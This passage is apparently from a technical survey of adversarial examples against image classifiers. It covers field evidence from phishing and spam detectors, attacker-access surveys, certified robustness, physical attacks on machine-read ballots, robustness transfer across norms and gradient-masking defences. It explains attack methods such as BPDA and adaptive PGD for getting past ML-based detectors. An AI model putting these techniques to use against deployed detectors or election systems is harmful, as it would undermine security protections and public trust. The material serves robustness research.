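In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages and gave uncertain results for 9,174 of them. Two of the researchers searched the screenshots of these pages for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had found 100, after viewing about 4,600. Most of the pages they rejected were unlike anything in the training data, for example because a brand had a new logo.

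The 100 pages relied on simple tricks. Of these pages, 25 changed the style of the company's name, 23 had a blurry logo, 20 used cropping, 16 left out the company's name, and 11 stretched the logo. The full list adds up to 147 because some pages used more than one trick. Phishers have used similar methods against text-reading software for decades. The researchers traced none of the pages to an optimised perturbation, but they acknowledged that it is extremely hard to tell a computed change from a good guess. Apruzzese and colleagues ended a February 2023 talk by asking whether real attackers compute gradients, and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

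This is good evidence that phishers can manage without small changes, but much weaker evidence that they never use them, because of how the researchers found the pages. If an attack succeeds completely, the detector is confident that the page is harmless and no analyst sees it. The researchers also picked out candidates by eye, which is a poor way to find changes designed to be invisible. Even if a perfectly random sample of 100 attacks contained no optimised changes, the true share could still be about 3%, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

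The same paper describes Facebook's four layers of defence against spam. The first three look for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, and behaviour unlike an ordinary user's. Only the last examines the post's content. A blocked spammer can't tell which layer was responsible, and someone who sends many test posts in quick succession will probably trigger the first. These conditions make it hard to search for a small change that works, but they don't show how much spammers alter their pictures.

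Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, gave an economic explanation in a discussion that the paper quotes. He said that computing an adversarial change is cheap, and that the expensive part is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious signature. He also asked why a company should prioritize this attack when so many more common ones already get past its detectors.

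### What outsiders can reach

To compute gradients, an attacker needs a copy of the model or a good substitute. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders could do with their systems. Only 4.1% described a system in which outsiders could both access the model and submit inputs, as a white-box attack requires. 34.6% described one in which outsiders could submit inputs, whether or not they had access to the model.

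Black-box attackers typically send a model many slightly different inputs and watch how its answers change. In the survey, 36.5% of respondents allowed outsiders no queries, about 15% allowed fewer than 100, and about 15% set no limit. Another 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that eight of eleven published black-box attacks needed. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume attackers have more access than they do. But about 24% of respondents allowed at least 1,000 queries, which would be enough for most of the eleven attacks.

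Grosse and colleagues' sample was large for this field but not random. They recruited through LinkedIn, Slack groups and personal contacts, mostly in Europe and North America, and 70 of the 271 participants left some questions unanswered. The answers about access show what attackers could do but not what they choose to do.

Attackers without the model can also compute changes on the model it was built from, if that one is public, and hope that the changes fool the final version too. Nearly half of the respondents (48.1%) had taken somebody else's model and trained it further for their own task. Raff, Benaroch and Farris report in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that attacks of this kind succeeded at most 33% of the time in a realistic test, compared with 100% for attackers who had the model. Getting one message in three past a filter may still be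 enough for a spammer.

Results from commercial services support this. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that common mistakes in measuring success led research papers to overstate how well attacks on cloud image classifiers work. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case about systems that detect intruders on computer networks. Outsiders can't see those models' gradients, and the systems aren't built to answer outsiders' queries. Citing earlier work by Apruzzese and others, the paper also notes that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder ever using gradients.

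Surveys of attitudes are even less direct evidence of what attackers do. In a 2020 survey of 28 companies, only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models. Companies may be ignoring a threat that hardly exists, or one they wouldn't recognise.

### Whether a robust model is worth its cost

Raff and colleagues, who presented their paper at a 2025 conference on AI, ethics and society, advise most companies not to build robust models yet. Their calculation resembles Goodfellow's, but it also allows errors to differ in cost. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that come from an attacker. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that attacks on the robust model have no effect, so it misclassifies attacked inputs only as often as any others. If all errors cost the same, the two models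 break even when:

z = A × p

If a model has 95% accuracy and 1% of its inputs are attacks, a robust model is worth having only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%, a loss of no more than 0.95 percentage points. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network lost 7.9 points, so it would break even if attackers sent 8.3% of all inputs. Goodfellow's method puts the break-even share at about 15%, because it includes the attacks that still fool the network.

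The result depends heavily on the assumption that all errors cost the same. If an error under attack costs k times as much as an ordinary one, the same calculation gives:

z = kpA / (1 − p + kp)

With 1% of inputs under attack and k = 10, the robust model can lose about 8.7 points, so Mądry and colleagues' loss would be acceptable. With k = 100, it can lose about 48. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that costs may differ this much. For example, a bank can often recover a loan it approved by mistake, but a fraudster may have moved the money abroad.

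They also count the computation needed for training, which they put at 100 to more than 1,000 times the usual amount, citing Mądry and colleagues. This looks too high, since the method in that paper takes only about eight times as much as ordinary training.

Eight case studies support the advice, most of them from a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In the clearest case of criminal gain, fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes (computer-generated imitations of real people) to get past a tax office's face recognition, and then invoiced the government for $77 million. They did not need a small perturbation. In another case, researchers defeated face recognition with a printed pattern stuck to a hat, which would attract attention, as Raff and colleagues point out.

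They do recommend robust models for some organisations, including banks, governments and companies whose models other businesses build into their products. Antivirus software illustrates the risk, since anyone can buy a copy and take it apart. They also expect attacking the models themselves to become the easiest option eventually, as companies block simpler attacks. If they are right, records of past attacks may be a poor guide to future ones.

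### What a certificate leaves open

Certified models are meant to protect against every change inside a norm ball. In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that a certificate is much less useful for security than its name suggests.

A certificate doesn't guarantee that the label is right. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that returns the same label for every input, so every input gets a certificate even though most of the labels are wrong.

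More worryingly, an input that an attacker has already altered can have a certificate too. Suppose a photograph of a cat has a certified l2 radius of 0.1, and an attacker changes it by 0.5 so that the model labels it a dog. The altered picture can have a certified radius of up to 0.4, but no larger, because two certified regions with different labels can't overlap. Researchers testing a model know that the original was a cat, but a company that receives only the altered picture sees the label "dog" and a valid certificate for it.

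Cullen and colleagues also point out that certificates usually don't cover rotations and similar changes. An attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to look for adversarial examples, which makes the search easier. A company that trusts the word "guarantee" may neglect other protection. The researchers suggest showing certificates only to people with trusted access, and say that the only reliable warning at present is an input's lack of a certificate.

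A certificate protects a correctly labelled image against any change within the certified distance, so its practical value depends on whether real attackers keep their changes that small. Cullen and colleagues call the size of a norm ball a reliable proxy for how easily people can detect a change, and cite Gilmer and colleagues, who argued nearly the opposite.

### Ballots read by machine

Elections are the best counter-example so far. Most US elections use paper ballots that voters mark by hand, and a scanner decides whether each bubble is blank or filled. Researchers have proposed using machine-learning models to make this decision. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada et al., 2026) considers an attacker who has taken control of a ballot printer and adds faint noise to the blank bubble beside one candidate's name, so that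 the model counts it as filled.

Voters look straight at the bubbles, so a noticeable mark could expose the attack. The attacker also can't choose a convenient starting image, because the ballot's layout is fixed. The standard rules' two restrictions, small changes and a given starting image, are therefore realistic here, unlike in the stop-sign story.

Kamal and colleagues also based their limits on expert judgment, which is a better basis than custom. They ran six attacks at six strengths each and printed the results. Six US election-security experts then looked at printed examples and decided by majority vote how much noise would go unnoticed. Each bubble was a greyscale image of 40 by 50 pixels, or 2,000 numbers. The panel's limits were 16/255 for l-infinity, 2 for l2 and 20 for l1. For two attacks that counted altered pixels, the limit was a single pixel. The remaining attack could alter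 20 pixels by up to 64/255 each.

The panel was small, with only six experts, and they were looking for noise. They probably noticed more than voters filling in a ballot would, so the true limits may be looser. The study also tested only a few strengths. For example, it tested nothing between one altered pixel and ten.

The researchers attacked four models, from a simple linear classifier (SVM) to a large modern network (CaiT), with 1,000 bubbles for each attack. They then printed the altered bubbles on a laser printer, scanned them, and used another network to clean up the scans. Across all attacks, strengths and models, this came to 144,000 printed examples. The table gives the accuracy under the three attacks that did most damage before printing, at the panel's limits:

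| Model | l-infinity: digital | l-infinity: printed | l1: digital | l1: printed | l2: digital | l2: printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 50.0% | 58.3% | 50.0% | 60.3% | 50.0% | 55.2% |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% | 70.8% | 0.0% | 94.6% |
| ResNet-20 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 97.1% | 0.0% | 98.9% |
| CaiT | 50.0% | 54.0% | 49.9% | 50.1% | 49.8% | 50.3% |

An accuracy of 50% can mean that the attack succeeds on every blank bubble. Half of the bubbles were blank, and Kamal and colleagues observed that models often misread all of these while reading every filled one correctly. The attacker in this scenario only needs the model to misread the blank ones.

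The attacks on ResNet-20 fooled it every time in digital form but were almost harmless after printing and scanning. The attacks on CaiT remained almost as effective. Testing only digital images would therefore have placed ResNet-20 among the two weakest models, although it was the most robust to the printed attacks. The l1 attack, which is less common in the literature than the other two, was the most effective against three of the four models after printing.

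Attacks that altered a single pixel mostly failed once the images were printed. Kamal and colleagues used three standard measures to compare the printed noise with the digital original, but none correlated strongly with how well the printed attack worked.

They also assumed that the attacker has the model's weights, because US voting standards forbid manufacturers from keeping specifications proprietary. In *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026) note that it is still unclear how this rule applies to AI. They tried eleven attacks that need only the model's outputs, on eight models, and printed 20,000 examples. At the panel's limits, three l-infinity attacks cut CaiT's accuracy on digital images to about 50%, but seven of the other eight had no effect. The gap between digital and printed results was even larger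 than for attackers with full knowledge.

These studies partly meet the challenge Gilmer and colleagues set. The attacker has a motive, needs the change to be hard to see, and can't choose the starting input. But Gilmer and colleagues asked for a real system, and Acharya and colleagues say US elections have not yet fully integrated machine learning.

Invisible marks also wouldn't hide the whole attack. Suppose candidate B would beat candidate A by 51% to 49% in a large election. By Kamal and colleagues' formula, the attacker would have to alter about 4% of the ballots, if every mark works and officials discard any ballot with two filled bubbles. About half of those ballots would go to B's voters, so the scanner would report two votes on about 2% of all ballots, but anyone who looked at those ballots would see only one.

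### Pictures that have to look the same

Image-cloaking tools, which people already use, are a more ordinary example. An artist who doesn't want AI companies to copy their style can run a picture through a tool such as Glaze before posting it. The tool makes slight changes meant to mislead a model trained on the picture. The changes have to be small because the artist has to start from their own work and doesn't want to spoil it, although many artists would probably accept a little visible texture.

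Cloaking still doesn't fit the standard rules well. Under those rules, the attacker studies a finished model and then alters an input. The artist has to publish first, and a company can train its model later, knowing how the tool works. Raff and colleagues cite *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit et al., 2022) as evidence that altering training data often fails. The interests are also reversed, because a model that ignored small changes would help the company and hurt the artist.

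An attacker can sometimes preserve a picture's appearance by changing something other than its pixels. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a 2021 contest in which entrants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors without altering how the pages looked. Four teams managed all ten. The winners and the third-place team relied on their knowledge of HTML, the code behind a web page, and left the visible page alone. The change to the picture was about zero under every norm, so a norm ball around the screenshot would not have described the attack.

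### Attacks that nobody records

All of this evidence comes from attacks that somebody noticed or imagined. In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse and co-authors found only 32 AI security incidents, even after combining earlier reports with new ones. They also found that published reports leave out details about the company and its system that are needed to work out the attackers' motives.

Subtle attacks are probably the most likely to go unrecorded. Suppose companies notice one in ten crude attacks but only one in a thousand subtle ones. If the two kinds were equally common, the records would contain 100 crude attacks for every subtle one.

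There is a limit to how much this can hide. A phishing page that gets past a detector still has to steal passwords, and some victims will complain however the page got through. Investigators could work backwards from those complaints. The absence of any confirmed case after years of publicity therefore makes it seem likely that most attackers use visible changes, though it doesn't show that all of them do.

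A random sample of inputs that a deployed detector had confidently accepted would be much better evidence than the pages it was unsure about. Raff and colleagues already recommend that companies carefully check random predictions to estimate how often they are under attack. When investigators found a successful attack, they could often measure the change directly, because a pirated video or a copied logo has an original to compare it with. If 3,000 randomly chosen attacks included no small optimised changes, we could be about 95% confident that such changes made up less than 0.1% of attacks on that system.

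A single confirmed case would be enough to show that some real attackers use small changes. The most convincing case would be one where police seized a criminal's software and found code that searches for the smallest change that works.

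## Whether robustness inside one norm ball carries over to other attacks

Between 2017 and 2020, several groups trained networks to resist one kind of change to their inputs and attacked them with another, to test whether solutions to the toy problem would carry over as hoped.

### What one ball guarantees about another

A network that classifies every point in one norm ball correctly also does the same in any ball inside it, even one defined by a different norm. This helps little on CIFAR-10, because neither the usual l-infinity ball nor the usual l2 ball contains the other.

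We can still work out what each ball guarantees by shrinking the other until it fits inside:

largest l2 ball inside the l-infinity ball of 8/255: radius 8/255 ≈ 0.031

largest l-infinity ball inside the l2 ball of 0.5: ε = 0.5/√3,072 ≈ 2.3/255

A model that is perfectly robust at the usual l-infinity limit is therefore guaranteed to resist l2 attacks only up to a sixteenth of the usual l2 limit, while the reverse guarantee, from l2 to l-infinity, covers somewhat more than a quarter of the usual l-infinity limit.

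The two balls also overlap beyond these guaranteed regions. An attacker who must obey both limits can move 254 of the 3,072 values by the full 8/255. On ordinary networks, the overlap seems to contain many successful attacks. Shirian and colleagues ran three l1 attacks on six pairings of network and dataset, and looked for the smallest cap on the change to any single value that kept at least 95% of each attack's success. In 11 of the 18 combinations, that cap was 8/255 or lower. These capped attacks stay inside an l-infinity ball of radius 8/255, so a network fully robust in that ball would stop them too. Results varied much more on adversarially trained networks, and no single cap suited them all.

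Anything beyond the overlap depends on what training does to the network, which geometry can't tell us.

### Other norms on the MNIST defence

Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network resisted changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and their laboratory ran a public contest to attack it under that limit. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped the limit. They computed changes on three undefended networks of the same design and then tried the altered digits on the defended one. Their attack, called EAD, looks for the change δ that minimises

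c × (attack loss) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

The attack loss is low when the network gives a wrong label with enough confidence. The l1 term favours large changes to a few pixels over small changes to many.

When any wrong label counted as a success, one setting of EAD fooled the defended network on 94.5% of 1,000 test digits. The largest change to a pixel in each image averaged 0.97, over three times the contest's limit. PGD reached its best success rate, 99.9%, only at ε = 0.8, where it covered the digits in obvious noise.

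Sharma and Chen argued that EAD's digits had little visible distortion, so the l-infinity limit was a poor measure of what people see. They judged this by eye, from pictures made at a milder setting that fooled the network only 39.9% of the time. At the setting that fooled it 94.5% of the time, the changes averaged 34.3 in l1 and 4.2 in l2. Goodfellow's lecture notes show a 7 and a 9 that are 19.9 apart in l1 and 3.21 in l2, so the changes were large enough, on average, to turn some digits into others. They may not have done so, but the success rate would be more convincing if people had confirmed that they still saw the same digits.

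A comparison with an undefended network is also missing. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) made one on MNIST in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, using their own version of the defence. Training against l-infinity changes gave almost no protection against l1 or l2 changes. The defended network had 91.1% accuracy under l-infinity changes of up to 0.3. Its accuracy was 12.1% under l1 changes of up to 10, compared with 12.4% for an ordinary network, and 11.3% under l2 changes of up to 2, compared with 8.5%.

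A weaker test would have suggested the opposite. Under l2 PGD the defended network still got 78.1% right, which looks like excellent transfer. An attack that ignores gradients and uses only the network's answers cut this to 14.0%. Tramèr and Boneh found the reason in the network's first layer, where a few filters compute roughly

max(0, α(x − 0.3))

for each pixel value x, with α a positive constant. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, with a value of 0. An l-infinity attacker can't raise them above 0.3, so these filters stay at zero. An l2 attacker can raise a few pixels past 0.3 and set the filters off, but the filter is completely flat at 0, so the gradient gives no hint about which pixels to raise. This is called gradient masking. The network had found a trick that suited one norm and happened to hide its weakness in the others from the standard attack.

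### Rotations and shifts

Small rotations and shifts are an obvious next test because they also happen by accident. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) lets the attacker rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels in each direction. This attacker controls only three numbers, so the researchers could try a grid of 775 combinations. A network counted as correct on an image only if it classified all 775 versions correctly.

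| Network | Unaltered | One random rotation and shift | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 99.31% | 94.23% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, l-infinity training | 98.65% | 88.02% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 92.62% | 60.93% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity training | 80.21% | 58.33% | 6.02% |

On MNIST, l-infinity training made the network much more vulnerable to shifts and rotations, and the shifts caused the damage. With shifts alone, accuracy was 34.13% for the l-infinity-trained network and 89.80% for the ordinary one, while with rotations alone the two were about equal. On CIFAR-10, the l-infinity-trained network did slightly better in the worst case, but both networks had very low accuracy.

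Rotations aren't especially hard to defend against, though l-infinity training didn't provide that defence. Engstrom and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image. Its worst-case accuracy was 69.17%, and it still classified 91.34% of unaltered images correctly. When they widened the range of training transformations and took a vote over the network's predictions for several randomly transformed copies of each input, worst-case accuracy rose to about 82%.

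The standard attack didn't carry over to rotations and shifts either. When Engstrom and colleagues used 200 steps of projected gradient descent to choose the angle and the shift, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network still got 62.69% of images right. Picking the worst of ten random rotations and shifts lowered that to 20.13%. The network's loss rises and falls many times as the angle changes, so an attack that follows the gradient gets stuck on a small peak. Testing rotations with only that attack would have made the network look far more robust than it was.

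### Training against several kinds of change

If robustness to one attack doesn't bring robustness to others, a designer can train against all of them. Tramèr and Boneh tried this on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity limit of 4/255, half the usual one, and an l1 limit of about 7.8. For each training image they ran both attacks and trained on whichever did more damage. In the last column of this table, the attacker may choose the better attack for each image:

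| Trained against | Unaltered | l-infinity | l1 | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| l-infinity | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| l1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| The worse of the two | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Robustness carried over far better from l1 to l-infinity than the other way round. The corners of the l-infinity ball have an l1 size of 3,072 × 4/255, or about 48, which is six times the l1 limit, so containment can't explain this result. Training in the l1 ball made the network robust to many changes well outside it. This is good evidence for the hope that robustness in the toy problem carries over to other attacks, although the better results came from l1, which fewer people used.

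Training against both attacks worked reasonably well here. The network was about five points less accurate than the specialist networks under l-infinity attacks and four points less accurate under l1 attacks. But the computation grows in proportion to the number of attacks, and the results on MNIST were much worse. Networks trained separately against l-infinity, l1 and l2 attacks reached 91.1%, 78.5% and 71.8% accuracy under those attacks, while the best single network reached only 52.4% against an attacker who could choose among the three. This was partly due to gradient masking, which kept the attacks used in training from finding the weaknesses that training was supposed to remove.

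An attacker can also combine attacks. Tramèr and Boneh trained another CIFAR-10 network against both l-infinity changes and rotations with shifts. It classified 65.7% of images correctly when the attacker had to choose one kind of change for each image, but only 56.0% when the attacker could combine them, for example by using half the permitted rotation and half the permitted pixel change. On MNIST, combining them lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%. Combining l-infinity and l1 changes on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by only about three points.

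Tramèr and Boneh also proved that on some data no classifier can resist two kinds of attack at once. Each input in their artificial two-class dataset has one strong feature that usually indicates the class and many faint features that are each weakly correlated with it. An l-infinity attacker can't reverse the strong feature but can make every faint feature point to the wrong class. An l1 attacker can use the whole budget to reverse the strong feature, leaving the faint ones unchanged.

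Suppose the l-infinity attacker alters an input from class A. The strong feature still indicates A, and the faint ones now indicate B. If the l1 attacker alters an input from class B, the strong feature now indicates A and the faint ones still indicate B. The two altered inputs are statistically identical but need different labels, so a classifier that does well on one must do badly on the other. When the classes are equally common, this gives:

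accuracy under l-infinity attack + accuracy under l1 attack ≤ 100%

The average is therefore no better than a coin toss. A similar result holds for l-infinity changes and rotations, because a rotation can hide the strong feature by moving it elsewhere in the image.

Real photographs are evidently less extreme. The CIFAR-10 network that trained on the worse attack scored 65.7% and 62.5%, which add up to 128%. The proof shows that a severe conflict is possible, but the experiments suggest that the conflict on CIFAR-10 is mild at these fairly small limits.

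### Attacks that the designer did not expect

Joint training helps only if the designer knows which attacks to include. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues built a test for the more realistic case where the attacker uses an attack the designer didn't anticipate. They trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, mostly to see how well a defence against one attack worked against the others.

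The main score covers six attacks. One uses the l1 norm, and another warps the image as if it were printed on rubber. A third changes the image's frequencies, which the JPEG format stores in place of pixel values. The other three cover parts of the image with fog, snow or a striped texture, and the attacker searches for the version most likely to cause a misclassification. Each attack comes in six strengths, and the strong ones are plainly visible.

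Some of these attacks are harder to resist than others, so raw accuracies would be misleading. For each attack, Kang and colleagues instead computed:

score = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies at the six strengths) / (sum of the best accuracies from training against that same attack)

A score of 100 means that a network does as well against an attack it never saw as a specialist that trained on it. The last column of the table averages the scores for the six attacks:

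| Training | Unaltered accuracy | l-infinity score | Mean score, six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| l-infinity, ε = 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| l-infinity, ε = 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| l-infinity, ε = 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| l-infinity, ε = 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| l2, ε ≈ 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Norm-ball training did help against attacks not used in training. The best l-infinity network scored three times as high on them as the ordinary network, and the best l2 network did better still. Training in the l2 ball substantially improved robustness to every attack except fog, including warping and snow, which have little to do with the l2 norm. But a large gap remained between these networks and those trained against a specific attack, which scored above 80 on that attack and often above 90.

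But a higher score inside the ball could also come with a lower score outside it. Training with an ε of 16/255 instead of 4/255 raised the l-infinity score by 17 points but lowered the mean score on other attacks by about 5. A researcher who tested only l-infinity attacks would have seen only the improvement. The stronger training also lowered ordinary accuracy by more than nine points, which probably explains some of the drop on other attacks, since a network that misclassifies more unaltered images starts every test at a disadvantage.

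The l2 network's advantage probably comes partly from the size of its norm ball. These images have 150,528 values, and in that many dimensions an l2 ball of radius 9.4 contains the entire l-infinity ball of ε = 6/255. The l2 network's training therefore covered every perturbation available to an l-infinity attacker at 4/255, and many more. Size can't be the whole explanation, since larger l-infinity balls made the results worse. Training against both norms together took twice the computation of l2 training and raised the mean only from 50.7 to 50.9.

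AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits and uses no attacker, gave a modest improvement. It raised a standard network's score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly increased its accuracy on unaltered images. The mildest l-infinity training reached 30.7 but lowered that accuracy by half a point. The comparison is only rough because the networks were trained on different amounts of data.

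*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) gives the problem a precise form. Let S be the set of changes that the designer trained against and T the set available to the real attacker, where T includes all of S and something more. Worst-case error on T is at least as high as on S, and the difference measures how badly the designer's assumption failed:

gap = worst-case error on T − worst-case error on S

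Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 results show why it is worth testing a network outside its own norm ball. The l-infinity and l1 networks look about equally robust when each is tested only in its own ball, with errors of 29.0% and 33.8%. When the attack can use any change within either the l-infinity or the l1 limit, the l-infinity network's error rises by 54.6 points to 83.6%, while the l1 network's rises by 13.1 points to 46.9%.

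The same paper proposes variation regularization, which trains a network so that its internal features change as little as possible across S. This should help if features that are stable inside S also tend to be stable outside it, which is a version of the original hope for the toy problem. The definition also leaves out attackers whose options don't include all of the designer's S, such as someone who can rotate a picture but can't edit its pixels. For these attackers, the gap could be negative.

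### Networks that ignore too much

Every test so far has measured whether a network keeps its answer when it should. A network can also fail by keeping its answer when the picture has changed enough to need a different one. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, argued that training for robustness inside a norm ball can encourage this failure.

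A simple MNIST defence turns every pixel above 0.5 white and every other pixel black before the network sees the image. It resists most small l-infinity changes, because few of them push a pixel across the threshold. But it also erases any stroke in a grey just below 0.5. Jacobsen and colleagues show two images that people read as different digits but that the defence makes identical.

To find such cases for real defences, they started from a test digit, say an 8, and searched the training set for the closest image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts. They then moved the 8 towards that image as far as the norm limit permitted, and 40 people labelled the results. People saw a different digit in 21% of cases under the l-infinity limit of 0.3, and in 55% when the attack instead changed as few pixels as possible, about 26 on average. On the successful l-infinity examples,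 robust networks' labels matched people's less than 5% of the time.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, went further and attacked a network with certified robustness. Robustness at large perturbation limits had once seemed out of reach on MNIST. When Sharma and Chen tried adversarial training at ε = 0.4, their network's accuracy fell to 11.35%, exactly the share of 1s in the test set, so it presumably classified every digit as a 1. A later method produced a network with 87% certified accuracy at the same limit.

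At ε = 0.4 an attacker can raise black pixels to 0.4 and dim white ones to 0.6, which leaves very little of the original contrast. Tramèr and colleagues made some altered digits automatically and others by hand:

| Altered digits, ε = 0.4 | People saw a different digit | Certified network agreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| Made automatically | 37% | 60% |
| Made by hand | 88% | 12% |

Guessing among ten digits would achieve about 12%. The certificate was still valid, because it guaranteed only that the network's answer would not change. The usual measure of robust accuracy counts each of these answers as correct because every altered image keeps the original's label.

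A smaller ε can't fully solve this, as Tramèr and colleagues explain. For an image x, let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that turns it into a recognisable image of another class. Under any norm that doesn't match human judgement, some harmless changes to x can be larger than ε*(x). If ε is below ε*(x), the network may still fail on those harmless changes, but if ε is above it, a network that is robust within ε has to ignore a change that alters the true label.

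A distance that matched human judgement perfectly would avoid the problem, but finding one is as hard as the original task. With such a distance, every image of a cat would be closer to any other cat than to any dog. A computer could then label a new picture correctly by finding the nearest labelled example, so whoever had the distance would already have a perfect classifier. (A learned perceptual distance may still be a useful approximation.)

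All the human labelling in these two studies used MNIST, an unusual dataset, and the limits were large. But Tramèr and colleagues report that even networks trained at limits below 0.1 were more vulnerable to such changes than undefended ones. In 2020 they expected the trade-off to appear on harder datasets once networks became strongly robust there. A 2024 study by Bartoldson and colleagues found that about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images lost their clear subject within 8/255, which suggests that this prediction may have been right.

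Sharif, Bauer and Reiter had already questioned the limits in 2018. In online studies, they showed people MNIST and CIFAR-10 images that attacks had altered by less than the limits in common use, and participants often took the altered image for a different digit or object. So closeness under a norm isn't sufficient for two images to look alike, and the one-pixel shift described earlier shows that it isn't necessary either.

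### How much carries over

On photographs, training in a norm ball gives partial protection against other pixel changes and several kinds of visible distortion. The best result on Kang and colleagues' six attacks was about half of what a network trained specifically against each attack achieves. Against rotations and shifts, the training barely helped on CIFAR-10 and did harm on MNIST. The background changes that Gilmer and colleagues used on MNIST fit the same pattern, since they also exceeded the limit the network had trained for.

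Most of these experiments compare a defended network with an undefended one. To judge years of work on raising robust accuracy, we need to know instead whether a network with 70% robust accuracy resists other attacks better than one with 50%. Kang and colleagues give the best evidence. In their results, increasing robustness inside the l-infinity ball at first improved robustness to other attacks and then reduced it. But they tested only one training method at different strengths, and later defences may behave differently.

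A better test would give defences from several years to people who had no part in designing them. They would write new attacks after the networks' release, using both gradients and random search, and have volunteers check that each altered picture still shows the same thing. The comparison would also need to adjust for differences in accuracy on unaltered pictures. If robust accuracy in the norm ball still predicted which networks best withstood the new attacks, the toy problem would have been a good guide to the harder one.

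## What the RobustBench leaderboard measured

In 2020 Croce and colleagues launched RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, so that one group would run the same strong attacks on everyone's models. For years, many published robust accuracy figures had been badly wrong, and so couldn't be used to predict how a network would do against other attacks.

### Defences that kept breaking

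*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to resist white-box attackers, and none came with a proof. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, while staying within the limits the designers had set. The other two defences used adversarial training.

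Defences produced useless gradients in three ways. Some included a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding each pixel to one of a few levels. Rounding usually erases a tiny change to a pixel, so the gradient is zero. Others added randomness, so the gradient differed each time it was computed. The rest repeatedly fed a network's output back into it, which made the gradient too small or too large to use.

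None of this removes the adversarial examples, and an attacker can usually recover a good enough gradient. Write g for the rounding step and f for the network behind it. The attacker runs the whole defence, f(g(x)), as normal, but works out the gradient as if g did nothing:

gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at g(x)

Since g(x) is close to x, the direction is roughly right, and enough of these steps lead to a misclassified image. This technique is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Against randomised defences, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs.

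The 18 weakened defences that Gilmer and colleagues counted in July 2018 probably include some of the same ones. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences whose designers tested them with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still bypassed thirteen defences, most of which added no robustness. Designers had often reused an attack that broke some earlier defence without adapting it to their own. In May 2026, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still described the field as stuck in a "persistent cycle" of new defences and attacks that break them.

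### A standard set of attacks

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, partly blame PGD, the attack that most papers relied on, because it uses a fixed step size and its results depend heavily on the size chosen. Their version starts with a very large step size, twice ε, and checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 of a 100-step run. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far.

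The usual loss function was also a problem. Suppose a network's three highest scores for an image are 10, 8 and 4, with the correct label first. These scores translate into a probability of about 88% for the correct label. Now multiply every score by 100. The network still gives every image the same label as before, but the probability is so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1, and the gradient of the usual loss becomes zero. Croce and Hein therefore added a second loss that ignores scale:

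loss = −(correct label's score − best wrong label's score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

In the example, the new loss is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 4), or −1/3, both before and after the multiplication. Switching from the usual loss to the new one lowered one CIFAR-10 defence's accuracy under the improved PGD from 79.67% to 41.16%.

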